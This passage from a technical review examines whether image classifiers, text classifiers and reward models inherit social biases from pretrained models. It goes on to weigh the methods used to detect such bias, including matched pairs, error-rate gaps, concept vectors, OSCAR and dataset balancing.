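All six networks associated men with cars after fine-tuning, including three that had barely done so before. Some of that association probably came from the photographs in Open Images. The study included no network trained on Open Images from random weights, so it is unclear how much of BiT-M's score of 1.00 came from pretraining. The surfboard test is better evidence of inheritance, because after fine-tuning on the same photographs, four networks scored below zero while the two with the most pretraining data kept strong positive scores.

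Ranjit and colleagues also calculated a "bias transfer score", which measures whether the pairs of image sets that were most similar before fine-tuning remained so afterwards. For pairs involving gender, five of the six networks had lower scores after fine-tuning on Open Images than on COCO, which is much smaller. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on a small data set leaves more of the old associations in place.

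But the transfer score is only a loose measure of social bias. Its p-values imply that each COCO score was computed from only about nine pairs. It can also stay high when a gender difference disappears. Before fine-tuning on COCO, BiT-M represented cars as more similar to men with cars than to women with cars. Afterwards the two similarities were about equal, yet the transfer score was still about 0.8. Much of the order of the similarities probably persisted for ordinary reasons, such as pictures of cars resembling other pictures with cars more than they resemble random photographs.

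### Biographies and occupations

The strongest evidence against inheritance comes from text. Much of it uses BIOS, a data set that De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019. It contains more than 400,000 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, and the task is to predict the occupation from the text. Researchers usually delete the pronouns before training, then use them to compare how well the classifier works for people described as "she" and people described as "he". For example, if it correctly labels 60% of the female surgeons and 78% of the male ones, male surgeons are 1.3 times as likely to get the right label.

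Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on BIOS and, separately, on almost 130,000 Wikipedia discussion comments labelled as toxic or harmless. Before fine-tuning, they changed RoBERTa's associations by removing a gender direction from its representations to varying degrees, adding random noise to its word vectors, or replacing all its weights with random ones, which amounts to no pretraining. These changes should have altered the classifiers' disparities if the classifiers had inherited them from RoBERTa.

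Reducing the gender associations in RoBERTa made little difference to occupation classification. Male surgeons were still 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to get the right label, however strongly the researchers had reduced those associations. The classifier without pretraining, which was single-task in the strict sense, learned much the same gender disparities as the one built on a general-purpose model, with a correlation of 0.93 across the 28 occupations. It was less accurate overall, at 80.4% compared with 86.3%.

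A regression gave a similar result. When the share of women in an occupation was 10% higher in the fine-tuning data, the ratio of correct labels for women to correct labels for men was 6.5% higher. When RoBERTa's gender association was weaker by as much as debiasing had reduced it for nurses, the ratio differed by only 0.5%. The gap was smaller for toxic comments. False alarms were 6.3% higher when the share of toxic comments among those mentioning a group was 10% higher, and 3.7% higher when RoBERTa's negative associations with the group were much stronger.

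These results do not rule out inheritance. If RoBERTa and the biographies both link surgeons with men, either may be enough to produce the disparity, in which case removing one would change little. To see what a classifier inherits, researchers have to remove the association from the fine-tuning data instead.

Steed and colleagues did this with the Wikipedia comments by deleting every comment that mentioned any of 50 terms for social groups, such as "gay" or "Muslim". The original pattern of false alarms disappeared in the classifier without pretraining (a correlation of 0.09 with the original) but remained almost intact in the pretrained one (0.93). The pretrained classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic even though the word never occurred in its fine-tuning data. The researchers suspect that RoBERTa had learned the association from insulting uses of the word on the web. But when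 they left even a small number of comments with the term in the data, the classifier without pretraining learned the same bias.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated these tests with another language model, BERT, and got largely the same results. They also deleted from the biographies the 75 words whose representations in BERT were closest to "he" or "she". The gender disparity then shrank in every occupation for the pretrained classifier and was close to zero for the one without pretraining. The pretrained classifier may have inherited the disparity that remained, or pretraining may have made it better at detecting the subtler clues to gender still in the text.

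A classifier can inherit reduced bias, as well as bias, from the model it is built on. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) first trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech in half of a collection of posts from the social network Gab, while penalising it for relying on words such as "Muslim". They then replaced the output layer and fine-tuned the model on the other half without the penalty. On test sentences that mention social groups, the model scored 10.0 on an index of how unevenly false alarms were spread across the groups, compared with 17.7 when the first stage had no penalty. Applying the penalty in the final stage worked better, giving a score of 4.8.

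The benefit was less certain when the first stage used posts from a different website. For a classifier of Gab posts, the index fell only from 14.0 to 12.2, which is within the variation between training runs. Freezing the encoder to preserve the correction helped in one of three cases and made the result worse in the other two, perhaps because a frozen encoder limits the classifier to simple cues.

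Jin and colleagues may have had more success than Steed and colleagues because fine-tuning was less likely to undo their change. Steed and colleagues removed a gender direction from RoBERTa's representations, and fine-tuning could restore that direction if gender helped with the task. Jin and colleagues changed how the whole network responded to group terms, using a task almost identical to the final one.

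### How much new data it takes

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, tested when inherited bias matters and how easily a developer can correct it. They trained one network to recognise gender in CelebA faces, as an extreme case of a biased source, and three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all layers of each network to recognise one of 11 other attributes, using 1,024 pictures. They measured bias as the difference in false alarm rates between women and men. Starting from the gender network produced no more bias than starting from the most biased of the other three for seven attributes, but it produced more for the remaining four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes).

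Inheritance was more likely when gender correlated strongly with the new label, when the new attribute was harder to see than gender, and when there were few new examples. A strong correlation makes the old features useful for predicting the new label, so training is more likely to keep them. The choice of source network stopped mattering at about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Networks trained from random weights were fairer when data were scarce, but much less accurate.

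Wang and Russakovsky then changed the fine-tuning data. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. A classifier built on MoCo had an AUC of 0.88, but its false alarm rates for women and men differed by 46 percentage points. Raising the women's share to 30% reduced the difference to 27 points without lowering the AUC. At 40%, the difference was 5 points and the AUC was 0.85. Giving more weight to existing pictures, which requires no new ones, had a smaller effect, leaving a difference of 17 points at 40%.

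The experiment shows that better data can reduce a classifier's total bias, which is encouraging for developers, but it does not show how much of that bias the classifier inherited from the general-purpose model. The original fine-tuning data linked bags under the eyes with men, so much of the 46-point difference may have come from fine-tuning itself.

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze most of the network. That fits the yellow square, which stopped affecting predictions once all layers could change. It doesn't explain why the link between men and old age survived full fine-tuning on women's faces. That link more likely survived because the new data contained no men, and so no examples that could have corrected it.

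A classifier strongly inherits the general-purpose model's associations when the encoder is frozen, when there are few new examples, or when none of them contradicts the old association. Inheritance is also stronger if the trait is easier to detect than the label and predicts the label in the new data. A classifier fine-tuned in full on thousands of varied examples will mostly reflect those examples, including any biases in them. Results from BiT-M and CLIP suggest that very large pretraining datasets may make old associations more durable, but two networks are weak evidence for a general rule.

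### Bias transfer in CLIP

Inheritance can be hard to detect even when the encoder is frozen. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) selected ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of social bias. They connected each to the same language model, froze both, and trained only the small network between them. The combined systems could describe pictures and answer questions about them, which are broader tasks than classification.

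The researchers measured bias before and after this training. One measure of the original CLIP models compared how often they found the right caption for pictures of different groups. Another checked whether one group dominated the faces they retrieved for descriptions that mentioned no group. Comparing these with four measures of the finished systems, across several traits, gave 28 correlations. The strongest correlation, between bias by ethnicity before training and bias by skin tone afterwards, was 0.61, and even that was not significant (p = 0.06). No measure or trait gave consistent results.

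With only ten models, a correlation has to be about 0.65 to count as significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate one. They also found reason to doubt that any single measure captures a model's bias. They sorted photographs of people into groups with similar content and measured the bias of 29 CLIP models on each group. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias over all photographs had the highest on pictures with guitars. The models' ranking by gender bias on all photographs was moderately correlated with their ranking on watermarked photographs (0.59), but not with their ranking on sports pictures (−0.01). Researchers who use one set of test pictures may therefore conclude that a model is biased, or that it inherited its bias, when another set would have led to the opposite conclusion.

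Ramos and colleagues think transfer was so inconsistent because every system had to fit the same frozen language model. Training made the systems' representations of pictures more alike, raising the average similarity between models from 0.940 to 0.994. That figure measures the overall arrangement of the pictures, so the systems could still differ slightly in how they treat social groups. The large amount of training data, including 558,000 captioned pictures, would also be expected to weaken inheritance.

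### Reward models

A reward model has one job, which is to score how much people would like a given answer to a prompt. Developers use the scores to train chatbots, so any bias in a reward model can spread to them. Most reward models are language models with a new output layer that returns a single number, r. Developers train them on pairs of answers, of which a person has usually chosen the better one. In the standard method, the model's estimate of the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

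P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

and the loss is the usual cross-entropy. If A scores one point more than B, the estimate is 73%.

A reward model has only one output, but it will score any answer to any question, so researchers can test its associations much more widely than those of a cooking classifier. In one method, exhaustive token search, the researcher asks a question that calls for a one-word answer and has the model score every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The scores give a complete ranking of possible answers.

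Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. They used 54 prompts, half of them versions of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asking for the worst thing. For this comparison they scored only words from two psychological dictionaries. One dictionary covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, meaning relationships with others (love, family, friendship).

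When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words of agency higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words of communion higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. The effect sizes were moderate, between 0.40 and 0.43. These preferences are relative, because even the Llama-based models had more words of communion than of agency among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 words of communion and none of agency.

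The same split appeared in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma language models assigned to these words before any preference training. To show that it carried over, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. They scored the full vocabulary every 1,000 training steps. On a collection of about 77,000 pairs, the difference was greatest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing.

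Christian and colleagues also trained reward models on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second collection. More data helped, but about 100,000 pairs or more seemed necessary to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. Even then, reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from the Llama-based and Gemma-based ones. The difference between Llama and Gemma was also striking in existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, though their developers had used a method designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues' own method may also have favoured inheritance, because it adds small adjustments to frozen weights.

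These results are about values, not stereotypes of social groups. The two are related, since people tend to judge others by warmth and competence, and recommendation letters often describe women as more communal and less agentic than men. But a model can rank "love" above "freedom" without associating either word with women or men.

### Reward models and social groups

Some recent studies have tested reward models on social groups directly. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used a set of rules to translate prompts and answers into African American English, then ran 17 reward models on both versions. All 17 matched the reference preferences less often on the translated texts, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12. All 17 also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03.

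Results were more mixed for pairs in which a person had written the African American English version. Six models significantly preferred the mainstream version and nine preferred the African American English one. Reviewers had rated one of the rule-based translation steps only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have penalised the translated texts more for awkwardness than for dialect. However, Mire and colleagues had to score the human-written texts without a prompt, which is not how reward models normally work. The evidence that the models are less accurate on translated text is stronger than the evidence that they generally score the dialect lower.

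*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a matched-pair test in which a Qwen-based reward model scored the same answer to two prompts that differed only in the race or gender they signalled. On average, the model scored the answer 0.243 points higher when the prompt signalled a white person than when it signalled a Black person, and 0.236 points higher for a man than for a woman.

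Those differences matter less than they seem to because, as the paper points out, some training methods compare only answers to the same prompt, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which answer scores highest. A smaller part of the effect could still influence training. Answers scored higher when paired with the prompt they were written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, even though the answers mentioned neither. A chatbot trained on these scores would have a slight incentive to answer people differently according to their race or gender.

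The broadest associations appear in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), which compares reward scores by race and gender over many prompts. The differences were largest for prompts about occupations. For race, some of the largest also involved political beliefs and descriptions such as "thug", "terrorist" and "exotic". So a model that outputs a single score can link social groups with a wide range of ideas. These links are much closer to the stereotypes of general-purpose models than anything researchers have found in a strictly single-task classifier. They could come from the pretrained model or from the people whose preferences the reward model learned to predict. Researchers could use Christian and colleagues' design to separate these sources by training reward models built on different language models with the same preference data, then comparing their scores for social groups.

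## Which tests can find an association, and how can they mislead?

Many commercial classifiers run on their developers' servers and return only a score, so outside researchers can't examine their weights or training data. The most direct test that needs only scores is the matched-pair test, which compares a classifier's scores for two inputs that differ only in the social group they signal.

### Swapping names and pronouns

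Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, applied this test on a large scale. They wrote eleven sentence templates, such as "I made [person] feel [emotion]". They replaced [person] with pairs such as "my daughter" and "my son", or with first names common among African Americans or European Americans, which gave them 8,640 short sentences.

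Fifty teams had entered 219 systems in a competition to rate tweets from 0 to 1 for anger, fear, joy, sadness or valence (how positive they were). The teams also ran their systems on the new sentences, without knowing what the sentences were for. For each system, the researchers compared 1,584 pairs of scores for gender and 144 for race. After correction for the number of tests, 167 systems (76%) consistently gave higher scores to one gender, and 186 (85%) to one race. Most systems rated sentences with African American names higher for anger, fear and sadness, and lower for joy and valence.

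The differences were mostly small. In the systems with a significant gender difference, the average difference was at most 0.03, though changing a single word could shift a score by as much as 0.34.

The percentages measure the consistency of the differences rather than their size. In the anger task, the 12 systems without a significant gender difference changed their scores by about 0.04 on average when the gender changed, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 in the other systems. Their differences went in both directions and cancelled out, so a system could pass the test despite larger differences if they were inconsistent. The percentages also depend on the number of comparisons. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad used only the four templates without emotion words, which gave 44 gender pairs, just 29 of the 219 systems had a significant difference, although the average differences tended to be larger.

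Many of the systems used word vectors or emotion dictionaries made from other data, so their associations need not have come from the labelled tweets. The organisers' baseline, however, was strictly single-task, a simple model that learned only from the words in the training tweets. It showed small gender differences and tiny racial ones, which varied by less than 0.002. It mostly gave higher anger, fear and sadness scores to European American names, the opposite of the usual stereotyped pattern. That pattern may therefore have come from the other data, though differences this small could also be due to which names happened to occur in the tweets.

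The wording of the templates can also change the result. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise sentiment and tested it with seven of the same templates. They then repeated the test with 40 rewordings that kept the meaning, for example changing "The situation makes [person] feel" to "[person] is feeling … due to the situation". Thirteen of the rewordings changed the result. Nine removed a significant gender difference, three created one, and one reversed its direction. An audit that uses only a few templates can therefore reach the wrong conclusion about a model.

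Language models can supply more varied sentences. *BTC-SAM* (2025) describes a method in which a language model writes test sentences about a chosen group and concept, then rewrites each one for another group. In one example, the model takes a sentence about a leader who earns "his followers'" admiration and makes the leader a woman. But the model might also change the tone, and the two sentences would then differ in more than gender, so someone needs to check the rewritten sentences.

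Even when only the name changes, a different result doesn't prove that the model is responding to race or gender, because names also differ in how common they are and in the age or social class they suggest. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) found that changing names substantially shifted the scores of models that rank documents for a search, but found only limited evidence that the models were responding specifically to identity. The study used nonsense words as a control. If a made-up word shifts the score as much as a name from another group does, the model may simply be reacting to an unfamiliar word. The ranking can still be unfair to people with unusual names.

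A highly accurate model can still fail a matched-pair test. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports an audit of four general-purpose language models used to detect hate speech. On a standard set of test sentences, their balanced accuracy, which gives hateful and harmless sentences equal weight, was between 95% and 97%. Yet changing only the group attacked reversed the classification for 10.5%, 6.2%, 2.2% and 0.9% of the hateful sentence templates, depending on the model.

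Matched pairs can reveal associations only with the words that researchers think to swap. Hartmann and colleagues found that all five commercial moderation services they audited missed implicit hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. Such messages attack a group in coded language, often without naming the group, so there may be no group term to swap.

### Editing faces

The same test works for photographs if a researcher can change the person's apparent group and nothing else. The survey by Dehdashtian and colleagues lists two collections of computer-generated faces suited to this, Transect and CausalFaces.

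The main risk is that the edit changes more than the group. Image generators learn from photographs in which many traits occur together. In CelebA, for instance, heavy makeup and blond hair are strongly correlated with gender. A generator that turns a man's face into a woman's may therefore add makeup, lengthen the hair and widen the smile. If a smile detector gives the edited face a higher score, it may be responding to the wider smile or the makeup rather than to gender.

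Researchers can ask people to rate both pictures on traits other than gender and drop the pairs whose ratings differ. They can also add only lipstick to the man's face, or have the generator redraw him without changing his gender, to see how much the editing itself shifts the score. But it isn't always clear what should stay constant. If a classifier responds to long hair, it will treat most women differently from most men, even if it ignores every other sign of gender.

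### Comparing error rates

A researcher who knows the correct labels and each person's group can compare a classifier's error rates across groups. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues did this in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026), using more than a million posts whose writers had labelled their own emotions. Across 414 combinations of model and emotion, error rates were consistently higher for texts by men.

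Such a gap affects anyone who uses the classifier to compare men's and women's emotions, but it doesn't show that the classifier uses gender. Suppose an X-ray classifier detects 95% of obvious cases of a disease and 50% of subtle ones, regardless of sex. If 80% of the men's cases are obvious but only 40% of the women's are, it will detect 86% of the men's cases and 68% of the women's. The 18-point gap disappears when the researcher compares men and women within each type of case.

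A gap in error rates can also arise because one group's labels are less accurate, or because the network learned mostly from the other group. In the case of the emotion classifiers, men may express feelings less directly or label the same feeling differently. The classifiers may also have learned from outside raters who recognise women's emotions more easily. Error rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

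### Test sets that are too small

Many test sets contain too few examples to establish whether a gap is real. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, considered a pronoun-resolution system, which works out whom a word like "she" refers to. Suppose it is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes, such as those in which the nurse is a woman. To conclude with 95% confidence that the system is biased, a researcher would need more than

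n = (2σ² + 2δ/(3γ)) · ln(2/(1 − ρ)) / δ²

sentences. Here δ is the observed gap (0.05), ρ is the confidence level (0.95), and γ is the smaller group's share of the sentences (0.5). Each sentence gives a rough estimate of the gap, and σ² is the variance of those estimates. Ethayarajh set σ² to 4, the highest value possible in this setting, and found that the researcher would need 11,903 sentences. That is 3.8 times as many as in WinoBias, which had 3,160 and was then the largest such test set. With WinoBias, the smallest gap that would count as established was 9.75 points.

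This is a worst case, because σ² can approach 4 only if the system gets nearly every sentence wrong. If it gets 7.5% of the stereotypical sentences and 12.5% of the others wrong, σ² is about 0.4 and the formula requires roughly 1,270 sentences, so WinoBias would be large enough. The number rises again when one group is rare. If the error rates stay the same but the group with more errors makes up only 5% of the test set, the formula requires about 8,600 examples.

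Small samples also make it easy to mistake a non-significant result for evidence that a model is fair. For example, Plisiecki tested his redesigned version of the Polish emotion model and found that gender had no significant effect on the scores it gave politicians' names. But the estimated advantage for women was 8.1 points, with a standard error of 9.7 points. The estimate for the original model was 9.8 points, so the data were compatible both with no gender effect and with one as large as before.

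Plisiecki therefore also tested directly whether the new network was less biased than the original. He subtracted the original model's estimated party and gender effects from the new network's scores. The adjusted scores would not depend on party or gender (a coefficient of 0) if the new network had the same bias, and would show the original bias in reverse (a coefficient of −1) if it had none. The coefficient was −0.78 (p = 0.012), which is good evidence of a reduction for party and gender together, though not for gender alone.

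### Testing sensitivity to a concept

Researchers who have access to a network's internals can test whether a concept affects its output without editing any pictures. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method based on concept activation vectors, which are directions inside a network that correspond to a concept people understand. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates it with a network that recognises doctors and the concept "woman". The researcher would proceed as follows:

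1. Collect photographs of women and a set of random photographs for comparison.
2. Pass both sets through the frozen network and record the numbers in one of its layers.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the photographs of women.
4. For each photograph of a doctor, calculate S = ∇h · v. Here h is the network's "doctor" score before the final squeezing step, and ∇h describes how h responds to small changes in the layer. A positive S means that a small step towards "woman" would raise the score.
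5. Calculate the share of doctor photographs for which S is positive.
6. Repeat the procedure with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and test whether the average share differs from one half.

The third step is much like training a probe. The fourth tests whether the model uses the direction found by the linear classifier, by measuring whether that direction affects the output.

Kim and colleagues applied the method to two widely used image classifiers, GoogleNet and Inception V3. They found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron" and a racial concept was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although neither concept was among the networks' labels. This suggests that a classifier trained to name objects can use signs of gender or race when they help.

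The share in step 5 counts only the direction of the effect, not its size. For a classifier's final layer, h = w·z + b, so ∇h is w and S is w·v for every photograph. The share must then be either 0 or 1 (unless w·v is exactly zero), and it will be 1 even if moving towards "woman" raises the score by a negligible amount. Researchers can avoid this problem by also reporting the size of S.

The concept photographs can also cause errors. If the pictures of women show more kitchens than the random pictures do, v will point partly towards kitchens, and repeating the test with new random pictures won't correct this. Comparing photographs of women with similar photographs of men would be better. Kim and colleagues also sorted other pictures by how closely they matched v, which can reveal an unintended theme. For example, when they sorted pictures of stripes by closeness to the concept "CEO", the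 top three showed pinstripes.

The researchers checked the method against a known answer by training four networks on pictures with captions printed on them, varying how often the captions were right. They measured how much each network relied on the pictures by testing its accuracy without captions, and the concept scores closely matched this. They also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output, and asked whether the picture or the caption mattered more. Participants were right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

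### Comparing where two networks look

Heat maps may be more useful when researchers compare them statistically instead of looking at them one by one. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) turns the heat-map comparison from the earlier Alzheimer's study into a general method called OSCAR. As in that study, the method ranks the regions of a picture three times, by their importance to the classifier under test, to a network trained to predict the sensitive trait, and to a baseline trained on balanced data. It then takes each region's median rank over all test pictures.

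If the classifier uses gender as a shortcut, its important regions should resemble those of the gender network. But the two may also rely on the same regions for legitimate reasons. For example, a hair-colour classifier and a gender network might both use hair. OSCAR therefore removes from both rankings of regions whatever the baseline's ranking predicts, then correlates what remains. This also fixes the flaw that inflated the correlations in the Alzheimer's study.

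Achara and colleagues trained hair-colour classifiers on 4,975 blond women, 4,975 men with other hair colours, and only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. The correlation was 0.96 for one type of network and 0.85 for another, and it fell as the researchers added more people to the two small groups. In classifiers trained to detect fluid around the lungs, using data with a similar skew by sex, the correlation fell towards zero as the data became more balanced.

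Probes were much less sensitive to the shortcut. One type of network encoded gender in the face pictures almost equally well after training on skewed data (AUC 0.98) and balanced data (0.97). On X-rays, the same type scored 0.92 after skewed training and 0.91 after balanced training, though another type scored 0.88 and 0.76. Removing the gender or sex direction from the skewed networks' representations didn't affect their performance, although their high error rates on the unusual combinations suggest that they relied on the shortcut. A test that removes a single direction can therefore miss a shortcut that a network uses.

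The researchers then checked whether OSCAR had found the right regions by weakening the features there and strengthening those in regions important to the task. This raised one hair-colour classifier's accuracy from 21% to 75% on the combination of hair colour and gender it had classified least accurately. When the researchers shuffled the regions, accuracy stayed at 21% on average. On X-rays, the same procedure raised accuracy from 26% to 30% in one network and lowered it slightly in the other, perhaps because the signs of sex are spread across the chest.

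OSCAR requires trait labels, enough balanced data to train the baseline, and pictures in which the same body part always appears in roughly the same place. Its p-values are probably too low, because they come from shuffling the regions as if they were independent, when neighbouring regions tend to have similar importance. All the networks in the main experiments had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they were not strictly single-task.

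### Searching for unexpected associations

A researcher has to suspect an association before testing it with swapped names or a concept vector. Some associations would be hard to guess. Hartmann and colleagues mention a hate speech dataset in which one author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones. A classifier trained on it could learn to recognise that person's style.

Grouping a classifier's mistakes can reveal such patterns. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites two methods, GEORGE and Domino, which cluster representations to find hidden subgroups with systematic errors. Domino uses representations shared by pictures and text, so a researcher can compare a cluster of pictures with many short phrases and use the closest phrase as a description.

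An image-and-text model might describe one cluster of pictures that a cooking classifier missed as "a man beside a grill". The classifier may have learned that men don't cook, or that cooking happens indoors. To find out which, the researcher would need new pictures of women at grills and men at stoves. The description may also be wrong, because the image-and-text model has social associations of its own.

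Searching through many groups also produces false alarms. Suppose a classifier is wrong 10% of the time, whatever the picture shows, and a researcher divides 10,000 pictures into 200 groups of 50. By chance alone, about five groups will have error rates of 20% or more. Clustering the mistakes makes this worse, because it selects groups with many errors. The researcher should therefore measure the error rate again on new pictures that fit the group's description.

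Grouping errors also can't find attitudes that a classifier has copied from its labels, because copying them doesn't count as a mistake.

### Thirteen detectors and a false alarm test

Running many tests at once may seem safer than relying on one, but only if each test can tell when there is nothing to find. *SHORTKIT-ML* compares 13 detectors that work on a model's representations, including probes, clustering methods and measures of unequal predictions. Its developers ran 12 of them on artificial representations in which they controlled how much two groups differed. (The remaining detector needs at least two sensitive traits.)

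Three detectors always gave a positive result, even when the groups did not differ. A fourth did the same when the representations contained 256 or more numbers, and a fifth did when they contained 512. Four others never gave a positive result in these experiments, however large the difference, because they depend on training behaviour or predictions that the artificial data lacked.

The developers recommend looking for agreement between detectors. When they required at least seven of the 12 to agree, there were no false alarms. But since three always raised an alarm and four never did, the rule in effect required agreement from at least four of the other five. It also missed a real difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the groups, though it detected differences of 0.5 or more.

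These results weaken some of the findings on real chest X-rays. On MIMIC-CXR, five of 13 detectors raised an alarm for race in RAD-DINO, a medical image model. Three of these always raise an alarm. A fourth always raised a false alarm when representations had 512 numbers, and RAD-DINO's have 768. The only other alarm came from a clustering method, and the probe did not detect race. The developers suggest that race is encoded in a way that a simple probe can't detect. That is possible, but one remaining alarm is weak evidence for it. The evidence for sex is stronger, because the probe detected it in most of the models.

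Even a reliable alarm from these detectors would mainly show encoding, as the developers themselves acknowledge.

### The tests compared

The table covers the main tests used in research on social associations. A "gap" is a difference in outcomes between groups.

| Test | Access needed | What it can show | Main source of false alarms | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs of texts | outputs | use | unusual wording or unfamiliar names | many rewordings, nonsense words |
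| Matched pairs of pictures | outputs | use | edits that change more than the group | human checks, edits that keep the group the same |
| Error rates by group | outputs, correct labels, group labels | gap | groups with different kinds of cases, small samples | matched cases, confidence intervals |
| Bias amplification | outputs, correct labels, group labels | gap | ordinary errors and the choice of cut-off | equally inaccurate labels, adjusted cut-offs |
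| Grouping of errors | outputs, correct labels, representations | gap | searching through many groups | new examples that fit the description |
| Exhaustive token search | scores for every word | use of particular words | the wording of the prompt | several prompts, including opposites |
| Probe | representations, trait labels | encoding | information that random weights preserve, flexible probes | untrained baseline, random labels |
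| Association test | representations | encoding | brightness and other simple similarities | untrained baseline, shuffled pixels |
| Concept activation vectors | internal layers and gradients | use | concept pictures that differ in other ways, negligible effects | closely matched pictures, size of the effect |
| OSCAR | heat maps, trait labels, two more trained networks | use, indirectly | regions that matter for both the task and the trait | baseline trained on balanced data |
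| Shortcut testing | ability to retrain the model | use | training changes that affect fairness in other ways | repeating the test on data without the link |
| Residualization | representations, trait labels | use, or need for the trait | removing real signs of the label along with the trait | pairs matched by trait, randomly reassigned traits |
| Deliberately skewed training data | ability to retrain the model | use under those conditions | other differences between the training sets | balanced training set of similar size |
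| Retraining without suspect examples | training data, ability to retrain | where an association came from | chance differences between training runs | removing equally many random examples |
| Several detectors at once | representations, trait labels | mainly encoding | detectors that always raise an alarm | data with no difference between groups |

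## Does balancing the data or hiding the trait stop the learning?

Developers can test where an association came from by removing its suspected cause and checking whether the association goes away. If a classifier still favours women as cooks after its developer has made women and men equally common in the cooking pictures, that imbalance can't have been the only cause. This conclusion holds only if the developer removed the imbalance completely. Developers have tried to remove the imbalance from the training data, the trait from the representation, and the inequality from the final decisions.

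### Balancing the labels

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, trained classifiers to recognise the activities in imSitu and the objects in COCO, without asking them to predict gender. They then trained a separate network, called an attacker, to guess the person's gender from a classifier's scores. For comparison, another attacker guessed gender from the true labels alone. The attackers saw equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

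The researchers then discarded pictures until women and men were equally common, or nearly so, for every label.

| Data | Training pictures | Gender guessed from the true labels | Gender guessed from the classifier's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3% | 76.9% |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0% | 74.8% |
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 63.2% |

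Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels, but in imSitu it barely changed how much the scores revealed. To account for the classifier's ordinary mistakes, Wang and colleagues also flipped true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as its predictions. The attacker guessed gender correctly more often from the imSitu scores than from these altered labels, by 20.5 percentage points before balancing and 21.6 points after.

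They attribute this to the many things in pictures that nobody has labelled, such as children. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of women and men, and half of each are cooking. A child appears in 40% of the women's cooking pictures and 20% of their other pictures. For men, the figures are 20% and 10%. Overall, children appear in 30% of the cooking pictures and 15% of the others, so a picture with a child shows cooking with probability 0.67, and one without a child with probability 0.45. A classifier that used only the presence of a child would label 30% of the women as cooking and 15% of the men, although women and men cook equally often.

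This may be why Hall and colleagues found no amplification in their artificial data when they removed the link between group and class. Inverting a picture doesn't add unlabelled features, such as a child or a kitchen, that the classifier could use in place of the group.

The result is weaker evidence of biased decisions than the paper's title suggests. Each imSitu label names one activity, but the classifier returns a score for every activity. An outdoor picture may get slightly higher scores for many outdoor activities even when the top answer is right. If men appear outdoors more often, the attacker can use those small differences to predict gender, much like a probe applied to the output. The classifiers also started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, so some of the gender information in the scores may have come from pretraining.

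### Gender in the rest of the picture

Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, looked for the unlabelled cues directly by training networks to predict gender from COCO pictures with various parts hidden. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| What the network could see | AUC for gender |
|---|---|
| the whole picture | 0.93 |
| the person against a black background | 0.93 |
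| a white silhouette of the person on black | 0.75 |
| the background, with the person's exact shape blacked out | 0.80 |
| the background, with a rectangle covering the person | 0.71 |
| only the size and position of that rectangle | 0.58 |
| only the average colour of the picture | 0.58 |

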